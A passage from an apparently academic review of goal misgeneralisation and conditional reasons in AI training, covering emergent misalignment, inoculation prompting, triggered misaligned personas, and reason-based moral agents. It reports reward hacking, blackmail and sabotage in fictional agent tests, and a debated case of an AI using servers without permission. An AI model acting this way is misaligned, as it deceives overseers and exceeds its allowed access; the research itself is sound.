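An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, which makes the failure easy to miss. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained with the coin on the right got it in 59.13% of the levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

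Other systems given correct feedback failed in similar ways. The first three examples below come from Shah and colleagues, and the last from Langosco and colleagues.

| Task | What held in training | What changed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Monsters were nearly always around | The monsters were gone | It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
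| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner always knew the order | The partner used a wrong order | It followed the partner and lost points |
| Evaluate an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 | Two values were always unknown | No value was unknown | It asked a question anyway, such as "What's 6?" |
| Open chests with keys | Chests outnumbered keys | Keys outnumbered chests | It collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

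The shield game is the easiest to describe in terms of conditional reasons, though Shah and colleagues don't use those terms. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for hitting a monster. A shield earns nothing but destroys the next monster that hits the agent. So an object's being a shield is a reason to pick it up only if an enabling condition holds, namely that monsters are present. Agents trained on 25-step games rarely saw a moment without monsters, and in 200-step games they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games did see moments without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

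Even the agents trained for the shortest time didn't ignore the condition completely. Their behaviour lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

The agent that followed its partner had more chance to notice its mistake, because its inputs included the reward it had just received. It could in principle have seen that it was losing points and started exploring, but it did far worse than an agent moving at random. Knowing the reward doesn't help an agent much if leaving its partner was never useful during training.

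The arithmetic task involved no reward function. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in its prompt. They instructed it to give the answer once it had all the values, so the condition was explicit. The model handled one or three unknown values correctly but asked a needless question when there were none. In the short companion article *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) take this as a sign that the problem can affect any learning system.

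These cases are evidence against blaming misgeneralisation in general on the reward function. They don't show how often systems trained with correct rewards misgeneralise in practice, because the researchers designed many of the examples to produce this failure.

One of their real examples is hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have seen too few harmful questions in training to learn the condition "unless the answer would do harm". The developers had also told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the reward itself left the condition out. One of the developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers. Each of these explanations fits the chatbot's answer,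 so we can't find the cause without knowing what the raters did.

To remedy misgeneralisation by adding variety to the training, developers have to know which conditions to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It books restaurants, which is what she wants until the pandemic makes her prefer video calls. Nobody would have thought to vary whether there was a pandemic. A system could instead keep several hypotheses that fit its training and ask a person when those hypotheses imply different actions, but it may ask too often if it acts only when they all imply the same one.

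### When some variation isn't enough

It is harder to find clear cases in which training varied a condition and the learner ignored it. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese in the test, the agent still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at varying positions in a region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese would be.

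So the learner partly ignored a condition that did vary. But this did little harm to its performance, because heading for the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the region is small. The small preference model that Mao and colleagues trained on reversed length preferences may be a better example, since following the instruction would have explained every reversal.

A learner can also pick up a condition late. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that trees were always plentiful, and chopping more always increased its reward. As it improved, it destroyed nearly all of them and received almost no reward for a long time. It then learned to leave the trees alone when few remained. Its success at chopping had created the variation in tree numbers that it needed to learn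 this, but in other runs, where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it wiped them out.

### Rewarding the means

The case for blaming the reward comes from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper studies a three-state environment where the agent earns 0 in a common state, −1 in a state that is a means to an end, and a large reward $M$ in the state that is the end.

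We can adapt this to the courier. He waits at the depot for an order, which takes 100 steps on average and earns 0. He then spends one step on the road, which earns −1, and delivers the parcel, which earns $M = 100$. Then he returns to the depot and waits again. He may also stay on the road for as long as he likes, earning −1 per step. If he always delivers, each round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If he stays on the road forever, he earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

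Now suppose the designer wants to encourage deliveries and gives 5 points for each step on the road instead of −1. Five points is only a twentieth of the reward for delivering.

| Average per step | Always deliver | Stay on the road |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Reward with credit for driving | 1.03 | 5 |

The courier who maximises the new reward never delivers anything. A delivery is worth far more than a step on the road, but it sends him back to the depot for a long wait. If he stays on the road, he can collect the 5 points at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small share of credit for the means leads to the worst average in this environment if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

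The courier has a reason to drive only when driving leads to a delivery. On this reading, the flawed reward includes the reason without its condition, though Marklund and colleagues don't describe their example in terms of conditional reasons. The designer could restore the condition by giving the 5 points only when the courier goes on to deliver, which would make always delivering the best policy again. Removing the credit would also work, so we can recognise the mistake without a theory of conditions.

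Developers can make this mistake unintentionally, because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. Someone comparing two short clips of the courier may prefer the one that ends on the road because they expect a delivery to follow. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clip, so it assigns reward to being on the road.

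Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by the long-run value of where it leads. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward equals that value, apart from a constant. For the courier, delivering would score about 99 points more than being at the depot, and being on the road about 97 more, so the learned reward would rate being on the road almost as highly as delivering, even though it is only a means to it.

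This is a mathematical result about one small environment, and Marklund and colleagues didn't test a trained system. They expect similar problems where a system can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily remain in an undesirable state that leads to them. They warn that their exact definition of mixing up means and ends is probably too strict for real reward functions.

The flawed reward can produce the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour later. The courier gets more reward by staying on the road only if the average wait is longer than 19 steps. If he trains on a busy route with a wait of 10 steps, he delivers every parcel. If he then moves to a quiet route and continues to maximise the same reward, he stays on the road. This is misgeneralisation in the broad sense, and it is caused by the flawed reward.

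To an observer, the courier on the quiet route would look much like the agent that hoarded keys, which also pursued a means after it had stopped being useful. But the courier scores as highly as he can, while the agent received points only for opening chests and delayed those points by collecting spare keys. The observer would have to score both behaviours to find out that only the courier's reward was at fault.

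### The same code, written for a lesson

Experiments with language models can test the role of conditions more directly, because researchers can keep the trained answers the same and change only what the user says. Betley and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. They trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models then misbehaved on topics unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

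In a control dataset, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

Writing insecure code betrays a user who didn't ask for it, but helps a teacher who needs examples of bad code. In Dancy's terms, which the researchers don't use, the teacher's request disables the usual reason against writing it. The models were trained on identical answers, so the difference in their behaviour must come from the requests. This is good evidence that leaving out a justifying condition can change how a model generalises, although these models learned by imitation, without a reward function.

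But the control was less successful than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and tested the models on eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to the questions alone, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. With the same note, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o models trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%.

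According to the note, the answer would also contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes. A model that had learned the condition correctly should not misbehave when given this note. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned to treat the mention of teaching as a cue for bad behaviour as well as an excuse for the code.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind the control as a training technique. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and remove it when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often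 used capitals.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code, and it greatly reduced the misalignment each time. One dataset contained only odd tastes in art and music, which do not seem malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless associates such answers with bad intent, and that because the instruction already accounts for this intent, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

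Their controls support this explanation, because the meaning of the instruction mattered. An instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. In another test, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a special marker, which made it misaligned only when the marker was present. Telling the model during training that it was evil did little to prevent this, but an instruction that included the condition, saying it was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual marker, worked much better.

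Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in four other settings, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, they studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, they asked the model for code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training were also better at preventing it afterwards, so developers can compare prompts before training to choose one.

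In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from a more realistic setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models learned reward hacking during the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products, and became misaligned in other ways too. Prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

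The reward in that study omitted the condition that a passing grade should count in an answer's favour only if the code does the task. This omission explains why the models learned to hack. It doesn't fully explain why they became misaligned elsewhere, since most of that broader misalignment disappeared with an inoculation prompt, which changes what the model reads but not how its answers are graded.

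### When the old context returns

Misbehaviour that disappears from ordinary tests may still appear in particular contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair their models with safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues studied this more systematically by training models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations was more effective. In GPT-4o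 models trained only on insecure code, it cut the rate to 0.41% with the coding instruction and nearly to zero without it.

In another dataset, recipes included poison if and only if they were for fish. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes answered the ordinary questions safely. But they gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

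These models don't fit any of the three ways to lose a condition. Their training varied the condition, and they didn't ignore it. They learned from harmful data that fish made a difference, and extended that lesson from recipes to anything connected with the sea.

Certain prompts also trigger misalignment in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues found that a test prompt about the kind of code the model writes could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with harmless prompts, such as one telling it to be "maximally truth-seeking". These also produced misaligned answers, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

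Their most striking example uses 90 questions and answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format. The researchers inoculated new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten training runs, but when those nine models were given the same instruction in the test, they called themselves Hitler close to 100% of the time. They also did so in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer instructions triggered the behaviour, so we can't use these figures to predict the effects of inoculation in general.

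The Anthropic results look better partly because the models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt then triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning triggered no misalignment. But the same change made little difference for Qwen3-32B, and the researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning.

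### A simple cue or a different character?

A system may misbehave in a new context because it learned a simpler feature of its training environment, rather than because it learned something like a reason with its condition left out. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the real goal when these are easier to detect or earn reward more often. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" is easier to learn than "find the coin".

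They also tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, since the coin had always been next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it had learned to go right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin from the same correct reward. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to them.

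A simple feature explains emergent misalignment less well. A model that had only linked fish with poison should write bad recipes, not give bad advice about making money. Many researchers therefore think that training changes the character the model adopts. On this account, the model infers what sort of assistant would write insecure code without being asked, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. It doesn't make this inference when a teacher asks for the insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant would write it too. Dubiński and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found features inside models that correspond to such a character and control emergent misalignment.

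The two explanations can be combined. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that a cue in the prompt selects the persona. This would explain why the triggers are sometimes superficial even though the behaviour they produce is so broad.

A model that had properly learned the teaching condition would write insecure code for the teacher, write secure code for everyone else, and answer unrelated questions normally. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models continued to write insecure code even without the inoculation prompt, possibly because the prompt mentioned malice in general and not code. Inoculation kept the bad character from spreading to unrelated questions but didn't teach the models when insecure code is appropriate.

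To separate the explanations, researchers could train one model on both kinds of request, with insecure code for teachers and secure code for other users. They could then vary the wording and the meaning of the test prompts independently. If the model follows a superficial cue, it should write insecure code whenever the word "class" appears, even when a teacher asks for secure code. If it has learned the condition, it should write secure code for that teacher, and insecure code for a trainer who needs flawed examples but never mentions a class. Asking the model unrelated questions would show whether its character had also changed.

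The evidence is mixed. The prompt that forbade unexpected characters used the same words as the training instruction but reversed its meaning. It still triggered the Hitler answers, which suggests that the models responded to a superficial cue. But the maritime question shared almost no words with a fish recipe, so there the models seem to have responded to the topic.

### Will capable systems have one goal everywhere?

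Researchers also disagree about whether context-dependent behaviour will persist as systems become more capable. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, one participant argues that highly capable systems will have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts. The other, Matt, accepts that they must be good at pursuing goals but thinks the goal they pursue may depend on the context.

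Their main example is a system that can carry out a six-month research project in machine learning. Matt thinks that if it runs short of computing power, it might know how to get into a server it has no permission to use and still not consider doing so, because it learned to plan with the methods that researchers normally use. In his view, a system can be general in what it knows without being equally general in how it pursues its goals.

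Matt's opponent replies that research constantly requires a system to notice what it lacks and find a way to get it. Any original project, the opponent says, would include more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than seeking extra computing power does, so a system that can handle those steps should handle this one too. Matt admits that he can't refute this, but points out that what a language model can recall often depends on how the question is worded. For example, a model may name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

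Another example is a system that developers have trained to prefer one scientist's style of research. Matt expects the preference to persist even where it makes the system less effective. His opponent expects the system to notice after a few months that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and to correct this deliberately. If the opponent is right, the system could also abandon a learned limit such as "use only the computers you were given" when it obstructs a project, unless the limit is part of the goal itself.

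The experiments on emergent misalignment show that models can behave like different characters in different contexts, which fits Matt's view. But those models mostly answered single questions and didn't have months to detect that a habit was hindering them, so the experiments don't test his opponent's claim that capable planners would correct such habits.

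## Do systems given explicit reasons handle new contexts better?

The systems that misgeneralised had to infer from rewards or examples what made an action right. Developers could instead give them the reasons explicitly. A robot told to pull someone out of a river because they are drowning might apply the same reason at an unfamiliar river.

### An agent that acts on stated reasons

Baum and colleagues designed a reinforcement learning agent of this kind, using Horty's default logic. In their example, a robot has to carry a package across a river over a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

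At each step, the agent goes through the same procedure:

1. It receives the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" or "someone is drowning". In this design they come as labels on the current state, so the agent doesn't have to discover them.
2. It finds the default rules that these facts trigger. Suppose it has learned to wait if someone is on the bridge and to start a rescue if someone is drowning.
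3. It checks whether a single move can serve both duties. If the only way to the drowning person leads through the bystander on the bridge, no move can, and the duties conflict.
4. It works out which duties are binding. If neither rule outranks the other, it picks one at random.
5. It rules out every move that doesn't fit the binding duties. If it has to wait, for example, it may do anything except step onto the bridge.
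6. From the moves that remain, it chooses the one its ordinary training favours for delivering the package.

A moral judge, either a person or a program, watches the agent. When the agent violates a duty, the judge names the duty and the reason for it. For example, the judge may tell the agent that it should have rescued a person because they were drowning. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks it above all the rules it just acted on. After this one correction, the agent always puts rescuing before waiting.

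That is quick learning, but "always" is a strong conclusion to draw from one case. Suppose the judge wants the robot to wait after all when the person on the bridge is a small child. If the judge says only that someone was on the bridge, each rule outranks the other, which is a contradiction. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to later work, though this judge isn't being inconsistent. The judge can avoid this by giving "a child was on the bridge" as the reason, as long as the agent has a label for children, but that amounts to putting the condition into the reason, as atomists recommend.

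Disablers are harder for the agent to learn. If a judge tells a courier with this design that he should have stayed at home because the sender lied, he learns a duty to stay at home whenever a sender lies, when in fact the lie only cancelled his duty to go. Horty's exclusion rules would capture this, but the agent cannot learn them because all its rules lead from a fact to a kind of action.

### The bridge experiment

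In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a version of this agent and tested it against one that learns only from rewards. The reason-based agent had separate neural networks for delivering the package, rescuing people and recognising moves that would push someone off the bridge. The judge was a program that put rescuing first.

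The reward learner used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which adds the moral rewards to the reward for delivery. The method calculates how much weight the moral rewards need for the best policy to put duty before delivery. This weight was 0.53 if the robot always began from the same place, and 3.56 if it could begin anywhere. The second weight had to be higher because a robot about to deliver its package has to turn back when someone falls in.

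Over 1,000 episodes, both agents always delivered the package and carried out a rescue whenever someone fell in. The reason-based agent's two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and each time it pushed the bystander into the water on its way to the rescue. The reward learner pushed no one because it waited for the bystander to move on. It still reached the drowning person in time, since people in this environment always took the same time to drown and a one-step delay did no harm. It had also learned where people fell in, and would stand there before anyone had fallen.

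The reward learner got better results, but Dargasz objects that it relied on details of one simulated river. An agent that learned to wait would be dangerous at a river where people drown faster, and one that stood where people usually fell in would waste its time if they fell in elsewhere. The judge didn't know the drowning time, so the priority it taught couldn't depend on that time.

She then added randomness to the environment. A person in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step, and a collision on the bridge pushed the bystander into the water only half the time. In each of these tests, the reason-based agent started 1,000 times from the position where its duties conflicted.

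| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues | Bystanders pushed in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The agent tried to rescue people every time, as the judge had trained it to do. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it arrived too late in more than half the episodes and still pushed someone into the water 45% of the time.

### Better generalisation or a different priority?

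Dargasz counts this as generalisation because the agent needed no retraining and kept to a priority that was reasonable for a judge who didn't know the odds. But any fixed priority stays the same in a new environment, whether or not it suits that environment, so a robot that always waited for the bridge to clear would have passed the same test.

The rescue rates suggest that each person faced the risk of drowning about two and a half times before help arrived. If the bystander moved on after one step, we estimate that waiting would have reduced rescues from 761 to about 685 at a 10% risk, and from 413 to about 289 at a 30% risk. It would also have prevented about 450 pushes in each case. Hurrying therefore adds more rescues at the higher risk, so the agent's poor record there doesn't show that it should have waited. Whether it should have hurried at either risk depends on how bad it is to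 push someone into a river where they may drown too.

The agent's priorities don't depend on how fast someone is drowning. Dargasz sees an advantage in this, since an agent trained on expected rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk goes from 10% to 11%. She also sees a limitation, because in real life a person's frantic movements could show that there is little time left. Such signs are what Dancy calls modifiers, though Dargasz doesn't use the term. They strengthen the reason to hurry, and an agent with a fixed ranking can't take them into account.

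The reward learner was never tested in the random versions, because the method for calculating its weight doesn't work there. A different reward learner, trained with varying drowning times, might have learned to hurry when necessary. The experiment therefore shows that the two agents had different priorities, but not which would have coped better with uncertainty about drowning.

Dargasz tested both agents on two other changes without retraining either. In the first, she moved the place where people fell in. In the second, a person blocked the right bridge instead of the left.

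| Change | Reason-based agent | Reward learner |
|---|---|---|
| People fall in at a new place | 99 rescues in 396 episodes where someone fell in | 61 rescues in 791 such episodes |
| The blocked bridge is on the other side | 438 pushes, 1,000 deliveries | 195 pushes, 477 deliveries |

Both agents failed badly. The reason-based agent still had its rules for rescuing drowning people and against pushing people, but its rescue network mostly steered it to the old location. Its network for recognising dangerous moves had been trained only on cases where a person blocked the left bridge, so it treated the right one as safe. Explicit reasons are of little use in a new context if the system can't tell which actions they favour.

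The reason-based agent was easier to repair. When the place where people fell in changed, it needed only a new rescue network, trained for 7,000 episodes, whereas the reward learner needed a new weight and 30,000 episodes of training from scratch. Dargasz adds that training on more varied rivers could have prevented these failures. On a larger map with three bridges, the reason-based agent still performed well, but calculating the reward learner's weight took longer than the two-hour limit.

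Rewards also still determined what counted as a "rescue" for the reason-based agent. The judge expected it to save the person who had fallen in first. But the rescue network got its reward only when nobody was left in the water, so the agent went to whoever was nearest, including people it had just pushed in. The judge kept correcting it, but the corrections couldn't help because they changed the agent's rules, not its rewards.

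### A governor for other agents

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, turn this design into a wrapper for almost any AI agent, including a language model. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment". It has three modules:

- The moral module applies default rules to the situation and works out which kinds of action are permissible.
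- The decision-making module contains the original agent, which chooses a specific action of a permissible kind.
- The guard checks this action before the agent carries it out, and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

A moral advisor, such as a user or an expert committee, acts as the judge. GRACE also makes the rules more general by giving them variables, so a single rule can require the agent to protect any private data, whether a patient's name or address. The premises can combine several facts, so a designer could write "if someone made a promise and the other party was honest".

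Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because the message reveals where the patient will be, it triggers the rule about private data but no other, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The assistant then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above protecting data.

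The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new rule requires the assistant to report the risk, but the old rule about wishes forbids it. Nobody has ranked the two rules, so the moral module permits either course and the decision-making module chooses between them.

Jahn and colleagues see this as a useful division of labour, because the underlying language model can estimate how serious the danger is. But one correction may achieve little. The advisor has just told the assistant to act when a patient is at risk, yet a request to be left alone makes doing nothing permissible again, and the decision goes back to the opaque model that GRACE was meant to govern. One could also argue that a wish made in a crisis isn't a reason to stay away at all, but the assistant's rules can't express this.

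It is still unclear whether GRACE improves behaviour in new contexts. Jahn and colleagues describe worked examples and mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how well the agent generalises, how much the moral rules reduce performance, and whether human advisors can use the system.

### Constitutions that explain themselves

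Developers can also explain reasons to a language model in ordinary prose. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave and that it uses in training. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks models need to understand why it wants them to act in certain ways, because this will help them apply broad principles in unforeseen situations.

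The new constitution compares Claude to an experienced professional who uses judgment instead of a checklist. It still contains some absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic tries to explain those too. More specific guidelines give Claude context it wouldn't otherwise have. Anthropic wants Claude to put these guidelines before general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

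OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, relies more on defaults. It also gives reasons for many of its instructions, but it mainly ranks who can override what. Some rules can't be overridden by anyone. Developers or users can explicitly change others, and context alone can override the weakest, called guidelines. In an example from the 2025 version, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

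The pirate request works much like a disabler, though OpenAI doesn't describe it that way. Within the conversation, it removes the usual reason not to swear, but it gives the model no reason to swear at the next user. The spec doesn't have to list pirates as an exception because it relies on the model to recognise when a context makes a guideline pointless. Preference models often lacked this ability in the tests described earlier.

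### Training on reasons and training on behaviour

A model trained on a constitution could learn only to recite it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which Anthropic trained models on reasons and then measured their behaviour. The experiments used fictional scenarios in which a model acts as an organisation's AI agent and can pursue its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

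The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They then made a second version by telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, be transparent and respect rules, and they deleted those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both versions but talked much more about its ethical reasons in the second.

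| Training examples | Misaligned responses afterwards |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| Assistant resists and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most relevant to new contexts because in those examples a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of scenarios with 28 times less text, and led to better behaviour in a broader set of tests.

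In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, none of which were about blackmail. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The difference between 15% and 3% is good evidence that something besides the correct action mattered, but it doesn't show that the reasons did, because the instructions also changed the assistant's tone and the character it displayed. In a further test, the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and the rate was 19% instead of 1%. The original advice presumably also contained reasons, so the rewriting improved either those reasons or something else. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

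These tests also don't directly measure how well models handle conditional reasons. Blackmail is wrong in practically every situation a company's AI agent will meet, so a model only has to extend a constant prohibition to unfamiliar settings to do well. A model that became too cautious about everything would get an excellent score. A test of conditional reasons would include cases where the usual reason lapses. For example, a model might have to keep a colleague's medical details private in one case but share them in another because the colleague had asked it to. The results also come from a company testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to replicate them.

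*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained preference models either on people's verdicts alone or on verdicts together with the reasons for them, then measured how well the models' stated reasons matched human ones. Training on verdicts alone worsened the match by about 4% on familiar material and 7% on unfamiliar material, and the models came to rely more on surface features such as format and length. Adding reasons improved the match by 12% on familiar material but only 1.4% on unfamiliar material, which matters most here. These figures measure the quality of the models' reasons rather than of their verdicts.

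In the other study, adding reasons didn't help. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about values in several languages. Its average score was 0.776 when trained on the answers alone, 0.759 with a short rationale for each answer, and 0.771 with general summaries of how each value applied across many examples. The differences are small. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept those that led to the expected answer, which doesn't guarantee that they gave the real reason. Together with the effect of rewriting in Anthropic's experiment, this suggests that poor explanations may teach a model little or nothing.

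### What examples can teach

If Dancy is right that nobody can list the conditions under which a fact is a reason, every written explanation leaves something out, though a large collection of cases might not. Someone can tell that one letter of condolence is kind and another is intrusive without being able to say how they differ. A model trained on thousands of such judgments could learn to respond to the same features as the people who made the judgments, even if none of those people could describe them. This is probably the strongest argument for learning from examples.

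As the earlier experiments showed, this works only if the relevant conditions appear in the model's inputs and vary from case to case. Variation can help even when it seems irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues added longer instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed to ordinary conversations in which users made harmful requests. Training on these conversations improved the model's behaviour as an agent faster than training on the plain ones.

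Jahn and colleagues point to Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers. It predicted such judgments accurately but had systematic biases, and they conclude that learning from data isn't enough. They also cite work that made Delphi more consistent by combining it with explicit moral rules. A committee writing rules has biases too, but it is easier to find and dispute a bias in a written rule than one spread over a million judgments.

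Explicit reasons and learning from examples are compatible, however. A particularist can say that the robot should have rescued this person because they were drowning, but would object when Baum and colleagues' agent turns that remark into a rule for every future case. Jahn and colleagues defend this step by saying that what counts as a reason is usually stable across contexts and that new environments mostly add new defeaters. Holists about reasons would accept that this is usually true but ask how the agent will notice the exceptions.

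Anthropic's training examples are closer to what a particularist would recommend. They consist of thousands of different cases, each with a discussion of what mattered in it, and the model has to infer how far each consideration extends. The drawback is that nobody can directly inspect what the model has learned, whereas an inspector can see that the bridge robot ranks rescuing above waiting and can quickly change that ranking.

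### Norms for a role

A third approach shortens the list of conditions by requiring less of the system. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating human preferences as the target. They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms.

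A role settles many questions about which facts are reasons. A courier should care whether a parcel is dangerous, but he normally shouldn't ask whether the recipient deserves a present. The therapy assistant's problem also looks easier when we consider its role, because the profession has already ranked the two considerations that GRACE's advisor left unranked. Professional codes commonly let therapists break confidentiality when a patient is in serious danger, and a patient's request for secrecy doesn't automatically change that.

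Roles don't cover everything, as the bridge example shows. Pulling people out of rivers isn't part of a delivery robot's job, but a robot that could save someone and carried on with its delivery would be doing something terribly wrong. So a role needs some general duties in the background, and deciding when these override the job raises the same problem of conditions. Someone also has to decide what the norms are. Dargasz raises this issue about the moral judge and warns against relying on public opinion alone. She suggests including ethicists, but this won't satisfy people who disagree with them.

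A language model may also stop behaving as if it had the role. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in a fictional scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. If a model learns its norms as facts about a particular character, it can stop following them when a new context gives it a different character to play.
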